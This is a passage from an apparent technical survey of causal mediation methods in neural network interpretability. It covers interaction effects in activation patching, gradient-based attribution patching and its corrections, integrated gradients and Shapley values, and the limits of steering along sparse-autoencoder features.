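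Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But the Chinchilla model also shows backup behaviour and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they describe this as conjecture.

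Their toy model of self-repair has the same structure as the earlier OR case. A component x normally copies an input u, and the output is x plus a backup term, which is 0 when x equals u and equals u otherwise. Changing u from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Resetting x to 0 while u is 1 activates the backup, so the output stays at 1 and the total indirect effect is 0. Setting x to 1 while u is 0 raises the output to 1, so the pure indirect effect is 1. The interaction is −1.

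The label "backup" only partly describes the compensation in the name circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled all three name movers and measured the noising effects of other heads again. The effect of backup head L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another backup head, L11H2, went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before. The largest change they report is in a negative name mover, L10H7, whose effect went from −1.25 to +0.27. Much of the repair may therefore come from a head that stops working against the right answer, similar to the late MLP blocks in Chinchilla.

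### Patching several components at once

Researchers can detect interactions between components only by patching more than one at a time. The noising effect of a group equals the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more members. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched whole groups of heads with their outputs from the corrupted prompts:

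| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Disabling every head lowered the logit difference less than disabling only the circuit did, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the effects of disabling the circuit and disabling the other heads had added, the fall would have been 6.19, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.52. The 118 heads outside the circuit support the right answer when the circuit is working but push towards the wrong one when it is disabled. Patching them as well as the circuit therefore raises the logit difference by 1.08 compared with patching the circuit alone.

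Within the circuit, the 26 separate noising effects add up to 5.66 and the denoising effects to 3.51, compared with a joint noising effect of 4.75. The modest gap between 5.66 and 4.75 is what remains after many positive and negative interactions partly cancel.

A negative interaction often means that two components belong to the same chain, so ablating one has less effect once the other has been ablated. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, previous token or induction head have negative interactions, the largest being −0.503 between L8H6 and L5H5. Positive interactions can come from overlapping functions. In the year task, ablating one MLP block lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. Each block had partly compensated for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understated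 their importance.

Vig and colleagues had already compared the summed effects of single components with their joint effect in 2020. For attention heads, the two differed by only 0.7% to 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0 but the joint effect was 112.3, and they concluded that neurons work synergistically.

Part of that gap probably comes from the outcome scale. Vig and colleagues measured proportional changes in a ratio of two probabilities, and effects that add in logits multiply in a ratio. A proportional change of 112.3 multiplies the ratio by 113.3, whose natural logarithm is 4.7, fairly close to 4.0, although averaging over prompts makes the comparison rough. The attention experiments used sentences with much smaller effects, for which the two scales give almost the same results.

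### Does a head's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues ask what single-component patching could ever reveal about two heads that work together. Suppose that head A feeds head B, and that one number summarises each output, a and b. If a researcher patches A, then B recomputes, and in the simplest case its output follows a straight line, b = ma + c. If the researcher patches B, then A stays at its clean value, a₀. Now take any theory of how the logit difference depends on a and b, and add the term

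k(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first factor is zero when the researcher patches only B, and the second is zero when the researcher patches only A. The original and modified theories therefore predict the same result for every single-head patch, whatever the value of k, so these patches cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when both heads change.

Single patches leave more possibilities open as the number of components grows. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single patches on straight-line connections fix only seven independent combinations of them, leaving 30% of the dimensions undetermined. With five components, they fix 16 of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These results depend on the connection between the heads. If it passes through a normalisation step, only polynomial terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and if it passes through a softmax,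 none can.

Trained networks do not follow these idealised lines exactly. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, every cubic term had at least a small effect under single patching. But patching both components usually made the hidden term much easier to detect, and in 171 of the runs it made the term's mean square more than ten times larger.

Visibility does not show that the interaction is actually there, so Kadu and colleagues measured it directly. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when A's output is u and B's is v, and let 0 stand for the clean output. Their four-point contrast is

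T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect while A is clean. T has the same form as the mediated interaction, except that the treatment changes one upstream head instead of the whole prompt. Ordinary single patching doesn't give Y(u, v) or Y(u, 0), because B recomputes whenever A changes.

Kadu and colleagues paired the circuit's four S-inhibition heads (A) with its three name movers (B) and tested 256 combinations of outputs in each run. In the median run, T had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Single combinations could deviate more, and the largest deviation had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small T in all eight sentence templates. The replication left unclear whether these pairs interact more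 than unrelated heads do, because most contrasts for the unrelated heads were too close to rounding error. Kadu and colleagues therefore still describe the result as exploratory.

The test fixes the name mover's output, so it leaves out the main way S-inhibition heads are thought to work, which is by changing what the name movers attend to. It tests only whether the later layers combine the two outputs additively, which they approximately do.

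This result is consistent with the interaction of −2.281 for L9H9, one of the same three name movers. That figure comes from comparing a clean prompt with one in which every name is different, so nearly everything that bypasses the head changes. Kadu and colleagues changed the output of only one upstream head, so their δ_B in the curvature formula is probably much shorter, and we would expect a small interaction. A name mover's measured effect can therefore hold in a model with one altered S-inhibition head but not on a different prompt.

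Measuring T directly takes only two more forward passes for each combination. Kadu and colleagues instead fitted a cubic polynomial to single-patch data and used it to predict T. Its median error was 7.45 logits, while predicting no interaction gave an error of 0.010.

### Counting ratios outside 0 to 1

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, propose a cheaper check for interaction. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an input into a few numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. The researchers changed a group of input features and measured how far the compressed representation moved. They then repeated the change with one encoder layer frozen at its original activations and measured how much movement remained:

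mediation ratio = (total effect − remaining effect) / total effect

They calculated the proportion of ratios outside the range from 0 to 1 and called it Nonlinear Interaction Strength. It was zero across 75 trained models. They concluded that the encoders behaved linearly enough for the decomposition to hold exactly.

The encoders would have passed the check whether or not they were linear. Their layers form a single chain with no residual stream, so freezing a whole layer blocks every route from the input to the representation. This makes the remaining effect zero and the ratio 1, whatever functions the layers compute. Roy and colleagues note that all the ratios were close to 1 for this reason and that the check could not distinguish between layers.

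Ratios inside the range would not show that effects add, even in a network with a bypass. The ratio is 0.75 in the earlier example with Y = X + M + 0.5XM, 1 in the AND case and 0 in the OR case. All three fall inside the range, although the AND case consists entirely of interaction.

A system with no interaction can also fail the check, because the ratio, like the proportion mediated, can fall outside the range when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. This contradicts Roy and colleagues' statement that a perfectly linear model always stays within the range. Comparing the effects of noising and denoising is a direct test for interaction and needs only one more patched run.

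### Remove the interaction or report it?

One could remove the interaction by ranking components on their pure indirect effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this on the name circuit, where it replaced one set of errors with another. The noising ranking puts all nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads in the top 26, but it moves the four backup heads that resemble name movers from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th. The denoising ranking keeps those four near the top but drops eight of the other nine, so a circuit based on it would lack most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

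A reasonable argument for removing the interaction is that describing a head's function in isolation, and reusing that description in other contexts, requires a number that does not depend on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description would have to control for interaction, but the only methods guaranteed to do so search through combinations of components, which is not feasible in large models. The pure effect does not provide such a number either, since it is measured in a particular context, the corrupted prompt.

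They recommend reporting the interaction as a finding, and cite Ikram and VanderWeele's argument that it often reflects a real mechanism. The name circuit supports this recommendation. An induction head that works only when the prompt contains the right names is functioning correctly, and the evidence for this is the interaction of 1.062, which accounts for nearly everything patching revealed about the head.

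As in the homework example, researchers who need a single effect can choose the one that matches the change they have in mind. If they report both effects with their signs and specify the corrupted prompt, readers can see how much the choice matters.

A component's interaction score does not show which other components it depends on. L5H5 and the negative name mover L10H7 both have positive scores, but their interactions with the S-inhibition head L8H6 have opposite signs. Disabling L8H6 makes L5H5 matter less (an interaction of −0.503) and halves the harm done by L10H7 (+0.630). A claim about how two particular heads work together therefore needs an experiment that patches both.

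## Slope-times-change estimates and ways of forcing the parts to add up

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but one sparse autoencoder can supply more than 24,000 latents for a single layer. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster method that estimates patching effects from gradients. The researcher runs both prompts, saves their activations, and then makes one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how steeply an output changes with each activation. For every component,

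estimated effect = slope of Y with respect to M × [M(1) − M(0)]

One backward pass computes the slopes for all the components. If a component's output is a vector, the estimate is the sum of each entry's slope times its change.

### A local product of coefficients

Suppose X goes from 0 to 1 in a linear system. M changes by a, and the slope of Y with respect to M is b, so the estimated indirect effect is ab. The formula is the same in a nonlinear network, but the slope holds only at the point where the researcher computed it. Attribution patching is therefore a product-of-coefficients estimate that uses a local slope for b.

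Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, write that path coefficients are unavailable when effects are nonlinear, as in deep networks. No single pair of coefficients describes the network on all inputs, but a gradient gives a value of b for each prompt.

Statisticians have a local product of their own. Di Maria, Rubino and Albano (2024), in *The derivative-based approach to nonlinear mediation models*, trace it to a 1980 proposal by Stolzenberg and define the indirect effect as

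(∂Y/∂M) × (∂M/∂X)

This reduces to ab when both equations are linear, and to a(b + hX) when the equation for Y contains an interaction term hXM. In the second case, the researcher has to state the value of X. Di Maria and colleagues do not mention attribution patching, so the correspondence is an inference from the formulas.

The match is also incomplete because the slopes differ. For a treatment with only two values, Di Maria and colleagues replace both derivatives with differences between the two conditions. The first factor is then the average slope of Y over the mediator's actual change, the second is that change, and their product is the exact change in Y. Attribution patching multiplies the mediator's actual change by the slope at a single point.

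This local b, like an intervention, avoids the confounding that affects a regression coefficient, because the backward pass differentiates the network's own functions rather than comparing prompts.

The estimate can be exact even when X and M interact. With the hXM term, the slope is b in the baseline run and b + h in the treated run, and multiplying these slopes by the change in M gives exactly the pure and total indirect effects, respectively. A gradient from the corrupted run therefore estimates the denoising effect, and one from the clean run estimates the noising effect. Errors arise when the slope changes as M itself changes.

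### The size of the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Let δ be the change in the component's activation, g the slope at the starting point, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome with respect to that activation. Then

patching effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

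Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, g·δ. The second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, is usually the largest part of the error, and the remainder shrinks with the cube of δ. In the earlier example of Y = M² with M moving from 0 to 2, the starting slope gives an estimate of 0, and the second-order term, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, accounts for the whole change in Y.

The interaction in exact patching also comes from curvature, but it multiplies the component's change by the change in its bypass, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed. Estimating the patching effect more accurately therefore does not change the gap between noising and denoising.

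Zhang and Wang turn the second-order term into a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|)

A small score means that the first omitted term is small compared with the estimate. At a score near 1, curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that wrong, so the score is better for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which are wrong. It was much more accurate, with an AUROC above 0.97, when the quarter of components with the smallest effects was excluded.

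*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) had earlier identified two causes of failure. Saturated attention can hide a component's effect, because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one word has a slope close to zero, even if the patch would move that attention elsewhere. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the gradient.

Most of the error in a slope-times-change estimate comes from the layers after the component, so a researcher cannot judge the estimate by looking at the component alone. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network after that neuron, across three model families. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

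### Correcting the estimates

The full Hessian is too large to compute for a big model, but the correction needs only the vector Hδ, which a second backward pass computes by differentiating g·δ. The Hessian-vector correction adds ½δᵀHδ to the original estimate and takes about three times as much computation as attribution patching. If δ is large, the researcher can divide it into K steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

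Another remedy is to average the slope at several points between the two activations. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) does this for features, using ten values between zero and the feature's actual value.

Zhang and Wang tested these methods on 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The method in the last column averages the slope over ten points while moving one head at a time.

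| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
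| Years, GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Years, Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | not reported | not reported |
| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | too costly |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too costly |
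| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | too costly |

On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction cut the error by 82%, from 19.78% to 3.54%. On factual prompts in the same model, it cut the error by only 8%. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation on the name task was too large for a second-order expansion, and the one-step correction more than doubled the error.

Curvature probably does not explain all of the remaining error. The average slope along the whole path, multiplied by the change, equals the exact patching effect, so the error should approach zero as the slope is averaged over more points. On the name task in Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Some of that error must have another source, and the same may be true of the factual tasks, where every method leaves large errors.

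In the name circuit in GPT-2 small, head L4H11 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching underestimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, which would exclude it from a circuit of 26 heads. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so a researcher using the score would have known to check it.

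Zhang and Wang define the correction for one component at a time, but an appendix describes a faster method that computes Hδ for all heads together and takes each head's correction from the result. Because the joint product contains cross terms, each head's correction then includes its own curvature term plus half of its second-order interaction with every other head. It therefore no longer estimates the effect of patching that head alone.

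Attribution patching does much better on sparse-autoencoder latents. For about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, its estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. One latent usually changes the residual stream less than a whole head does, and the second-order error falls with the square of the change. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also reports generally good estimates for latents, except in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, though some estimates were too low.

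### Learning from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposed measuring some components' effects exactly and using the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the test error, and a component misestimated on one set of prompts tended to be misestimated on another. Errors on a single prompt also tended to have the same sign.

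For a single prompt, the method patches a sample of components chosen to cover small and large estimates. It adds the sample's median error to every estimate that it will not check, then uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer on Gemma-2-9B, whose layers have 14,336 MLP neurons each, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The random part of the sample matters, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

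The method learns a separate correction for each component over many prompts. This reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the name task in one of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection bias caused the increase, because the calibration patches had favoured components with large estimates. The correction assumes that the measured errors are typical of the unmeasured ones, and checking this requires further exact patches.

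### Averaging until the parts sum to the total

All these corrections are meant to estimate the exact effect of patching one component. The exact effects of individual components need not add up to the total, so even perfect estimates would not restore the additive identity. Integrated gradients and Shapley values restore it by construction.

Integrated gradients moves all the parts together, in a straight line from their baseline values to their final ones. Each part's share is its change multiplied by its average slope along that line:

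share of part i = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + t(x − x')) dt

Here x' is the baseline, x is the final point and t runs from 0 to 1. At each small step, the output changes by the sum of every part's slope times its small change, so adding up the steps gives the total change in the output exactly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method for a network's inputs.

The averaged-slope column in the table above uses the same integral but moves one head while holding the others fixed, so it estimates a patching effect. Moving every activation at once takes far less compute, since one set of passes serves all the components. But Zhang and Wang point out that each component's share then includes its interactions with everything else that moved, so it measures something other than the patching effect. The shares of internal components also sum to the total only if the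 components together carry the whole effect and none feeds into another, since components in series would be counted twice.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The parts change from baseline to final value one after another, and each receives the change in output that occurs when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. With only two parts, X and M, there are two orders. If X changes first, M receives the total indirect effect. If M changes first, it receives the pure indirect effect. Its Shapley value is therefore

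½ (pure indirect + total indirect) = pure indirect + ½ mediated interaction

The AND case, Y = XM, shows how the rules differ. When X and M both move from 0 to 1, so does Y. The slope with respect to X is M, and the slope with respect to M is X, so both slopes are 0 at the start and 1 at the end. Halfway along the straight line between these points, both are 0.5, which is also their average over the line.

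| Rule | Share of X | Share of M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting slope × change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final slope × change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change X first, then M | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change M first, then X | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Y is linear in M for any fixed X, so the starting slope gives M's exact denoising effect and the final slope gives its exact noising effect. The slopes still miss the total because the whole effect is interaction.

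### The case for dividing the interaction

The equal split has the advantage of not depending on whether the researcher treats the "nurse" or the "man" prompt as the baseline, because reversing the two conditions only changes the sign of each share. It also credits both causes in the OR case, where either cause is enough. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each cause 0.5 there, while the final slopes are both 0.

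Supporters also argue from axioms. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) lists four properties that an attribution method might reasonably have:

- The shares sum to the change in output.
- A variable that the function does not depend on receives nothing.
- Two networks that compute the same function receive the same shares.
- The shares for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate shares.

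Any method with all four properties is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. A path method moves the variables from start to finish along some route and adds up slope times change on the way. Integrated gradients is the only single-path method that also treats interchangeable variables equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies it with the Aumann–Shapley rule for dividing the cost of a shared facility among its users.

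The axioms leave more freedom than this suggests. The inputs can also be changed one at a time, X first or M first, and a weighted average of these two paths can give M any share of Y = XM from 0 to 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates that each path gives a different attribution method. Requiring equal treatment of X and M settles the case of XM, but *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* notes that averages of several paths can also satisfy that requirement. Shapley values are one such average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proofs singling out integrated gradients assume the class of methods and the path from the start.

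### Why the shares are a convention

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide an interaction differently when its two variables have different exponents. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) show in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* that integrated gradients divides an interaction in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally among the variables involved. For Y = XM², integrated gradients gives M two thirds and X one third, while Shapley values give each half. Deng and colleagues require that an interaction be attributed only to the variables in it. Both splits meet this requirement, which does not determine the proportions.

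XM and XM² both give 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the four patching runs. Integrated gradients gives different results for them only because it uses points partway along the line, such as X = 0.5 and M = 0.5. If X is a change from "nurse" to "man", no prompt corresponds to such a point.

Shapley values avoid the intermediate points but depend on how the researcher divides up the system. Suppose the effect of X runs through two heads and both are needed, so that Y = X₁X₂M. M's share is a half if the researcher patches the two heads as one unit and a third if they are separate units, although nothing about M has changed. Researchers can divide a network into layers, heads, neurons or latents, so this choice comes up in every study.

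The shares also don't predict the effect of patching a component. For Y = XM, restoring M alone changes nothing, while removing M alone eliminates the whole effect. Neither patch changes Y by 0.5. For name mover L9H9, the denoising effect is 2.575 and the noising effect is 0.294. If everything that bypasses the head counts as the other part, the head's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 1.43. Averaging discards the large difference between them, which is the most informative thing about the head.

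A share could still be useful for finding components if it ranked them well. Zhang and Wang ranked the connections between components and measured how well each model performed with only the top-ranked ones. Moving all the activations together gave better results than attribution patching in all six combinations of model and task. They also measured how closely the reduced network matched the full one, and there it did better in only three. Their five-step correction, which aims to estimate isolated effects, beat both methods on both measures in five of the six. So averaging along the joint path can improve a ranking, but these results do not favour it over better estimates of isolated effects.

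### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit for methods that meet two conditions. The shares must sum to the total, and when a function has no interactions, the method must treat each variable as it would if that variable were on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The user wants to know how the model behaves near a particular input, for example whether raising one variable would raise the output.

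When a method's shares must sum to the total change, they do not determine how the function behaves near the input. For example, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare f(x) = x with f(x) = 3x − 2x². Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any such method gives the only variable a share of 1. But at x = 1 the first function is rising and the second is falling.

The theorem extends this to any model class that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, which includes ordinary neural networks. For any test based only on the shares, the guaranteed rate of correct positives plus the guaranteed rate of correct negatives is at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. But the gradient gives the correct answer for a small enough change.

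These guarantees are for the worst case, and trained networks might do better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing, both when used to decide whether to raise or lower a variable and when used to find variables with little effect. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

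The theorem concerns small changes near an input, whereas activation patching usually makes a large change, replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. With one variable, the share equals f(1) − f(0), so it predicts that large change exactly. The shares fail to predict the effect of patching when variables interact, as in Y = XM. Both problems arise because requiring the shares to add up fixes their sum but doesn't require any individual share to match the result of an experiment.

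Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. If the question is what one component contributes to a change between two prompts, answering it takes two patched runs. For Y = XM, these runs give 0 and 1.

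## Whether an internal feature can be set on its own

An indirect effect compares runs that differ only in the mediator's value, so researchers must be able to change that value and nothing else. The philosopher James Woodward set out the requirements for such an intervention in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For a mediator M and an outcome Y, the intervention must alone determine M's value, overriding M's usual causes. It must affect Y only through M, and it must be unrelated to anything that affects Y by another route. Rerunning a network on the same prompt meets the last requirement, because everything the intervention doesn't affect stays the same.

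Philosophers call an intervention on M "fat-handed" if it also affects Y by a route that avoids M. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure but also thins the blood is a fat-handed way to test how blood pressure affects stroke risk.

Setting M to a new value must also have a clear meaning. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which doctors believed protected against it. A diet that adds 10 units of LDL raises the total as much as one that adds 10 units of HDL, but the two diets affect the heart differently. Total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease unless we specify how the total changes.

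Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about whether, and in what sense, a cause must be manipulable. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and concluded that attributes such as sex or race are not causes, because no experiment could assign them. Pearl holds that a causal model defines a variable's effect whether or not anyone can manipulate it. Woodward requires only that an intervention be conceivable, not that anyone could carry it out. In a neural network, researchers can usually carry out an intervention, because they can overwrite any number. But they cannot "make the model more truthful" until they choose which numbers to change, and different choices may have different effects.

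### Components, features and concepts

The output of an attention head or MLP block can meet all these requirements. Replacing it leaves everything that bypasses it unchanged, so any change in the model's answer must have come through it. Its new value is well defined too, because the researcher saved it from another run. (Patching one component at a time can still miss interactions between components.)

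A feature is only a number computed from an activation vector h, namely w·h, where w is the feature's direction. To raise it by 1, a researcher can add to h any vector Δ for which w·Δ = 1. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the possible choices of Δ form a 767-dimensional set, and every choice gives the same feature value.

The usual edit moves the activation along one direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. An edit Δ also changes any other feature whose direction u overlaps with it, by an amount u·Δ. If later layers use that feature, the edit is fat-handed.

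Sparse autoencoders supply a specific Δ for each latent, called its decoder direction, but they reconstruct the activation with some error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction also deletes this error, so the measured effect mixes the two changes. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the edited latent's contribution:

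new activation = old activation + (change in latent) × (decoder direction)

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common problems in determining what a latent stands for. A dictionary may split one concept among several latents, so ablating one of them understates the concept's role. A specialised latent may also absorb a broader property. For instance, a latent for one city might also encode that the word is a place name, while the general place-name latent stays at zero. Setting the general latent to zero would then change nothing, even though the information is present and the model may be using it.

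A concept such as toxicity or confidence is harder still to set on its own, because the feature may track it only partly. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt two criteria for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part becomes active when the concept occurs in the input, and manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the output. They point out that the usual labels for latents address only the first criterion, because a second language model writes each label after seeing texts that activate the latent, but not how the latent affects the output.

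Steering is meant to supply the missing evidence by setting a feature directly. Ronge and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum value. When asked how to get to a nearby grocery store, the model answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". The feature clearly influences what the model writes about. But it is hard to say what five times the maximum amount of transit infrastructure would be in the world, so the experiment does not measure the effect of any definite change in the concept. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results in Llama 3.1, they could extract and steer features, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

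### Reading a feature and writing it

The best direction for measuring a quantity is often the wrong one for changing it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, s + n and n, where s is the quantity we want to measure and n is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives s exactly, so the best direction for measuring s is (1, −1). But when s rises by 1 in a real run while n stays the same, the activation moves by (1, 0). Moving the activation along (1, −1) until the measured value rises by 1 shifts it by (0.5, −0.5) instead, so the first coordinate rises by half as much as it should and the second falls when it should stay the same.

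Even an accurate reading may come from a part of the activation that has no effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of an activation whose two coordinates are always equal, where the output is the second coordinate. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, and regressing the output on it gives a slope of 1, but changing the first coordinate alone does not change the output.

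Researchers usually look for latents whose activations vary with a behaviour, then steer or ablate them. Guo and colleagues tested how well this correlation predicts the effect of editing a latent, using four language models and tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. For each latent, they fitted a linear probe, here a regression of the model's output on the latent's activation at the last token, and used its slope to predict the effect of an edit. They compared this prediction with the gradient-based one used in attribution patching.

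| Model | Gradient slope as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Ablations whose direction the gradient predicted | Ablations whose direction the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The gradient accurately predicted the effects of small edits. When the researchers steered by a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of the actual effect to the gradient's prediction was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. The probe's slopes were typically more than a hundred times too large.

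Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, so the probe's scores of 17% to 35% do not mean that it was systematically backwards. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected latents that had an effect. Nearly all of these latents were never active at the last token, the only position the probe read, and ablating them changed the activations at earlier tokens.

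The difference affects which latents a researcher would choose. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-9B, though they selected this example after seeing the overall results. The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by an activation-based score barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this edit was a quarter the size of the first.

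Data from prompts can show how the output responds only to the changes in activations that those prompts produce. If natural activations never vary in some direction, two networks can produce the same outputs on every prompt and still respond in opposite ways to a push in that direction. Guo and colleagues prove that, in this case, no statistic calculated from activations and outputs alone can determine the effect of that push without further assumptions about the network. In their comparisons, which used groups of at most 11 prompts, almost all of the steering edit lay outside the observed variation. More prompts would cover more directions, but possibly not all of them.

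A gradient or a patched run gives the effect of editing a direction, but does not show that the unedited network ever uses that direction.

### A dormant path

Suppose an activation is always (s, 0), where s depends on the prompt, and the output is the second coordinate. Then s never affects the output, which is 0 for every prompt. A researcher patches from a prompt with s = 1 into a prompt with s = 0, along the direction (1, 1)/√2.

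The reading along that direction is 1/√2 in the first run and 0 in the second. The patch adds the difference, multiplied by the direction, to the second run's activation:

(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The output therefore moves from 0 to 0.5. Other patches between the same two runs have no effect:

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
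| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Only the first coordinate differs between the prompts, and only the second affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. The activation differs between the prompts along the combined direction (1, 1)/√2, which also affects the output. Patching along this direction therefore gives an effect of 0.5, even though the indirect effect through the whole activation is zero.

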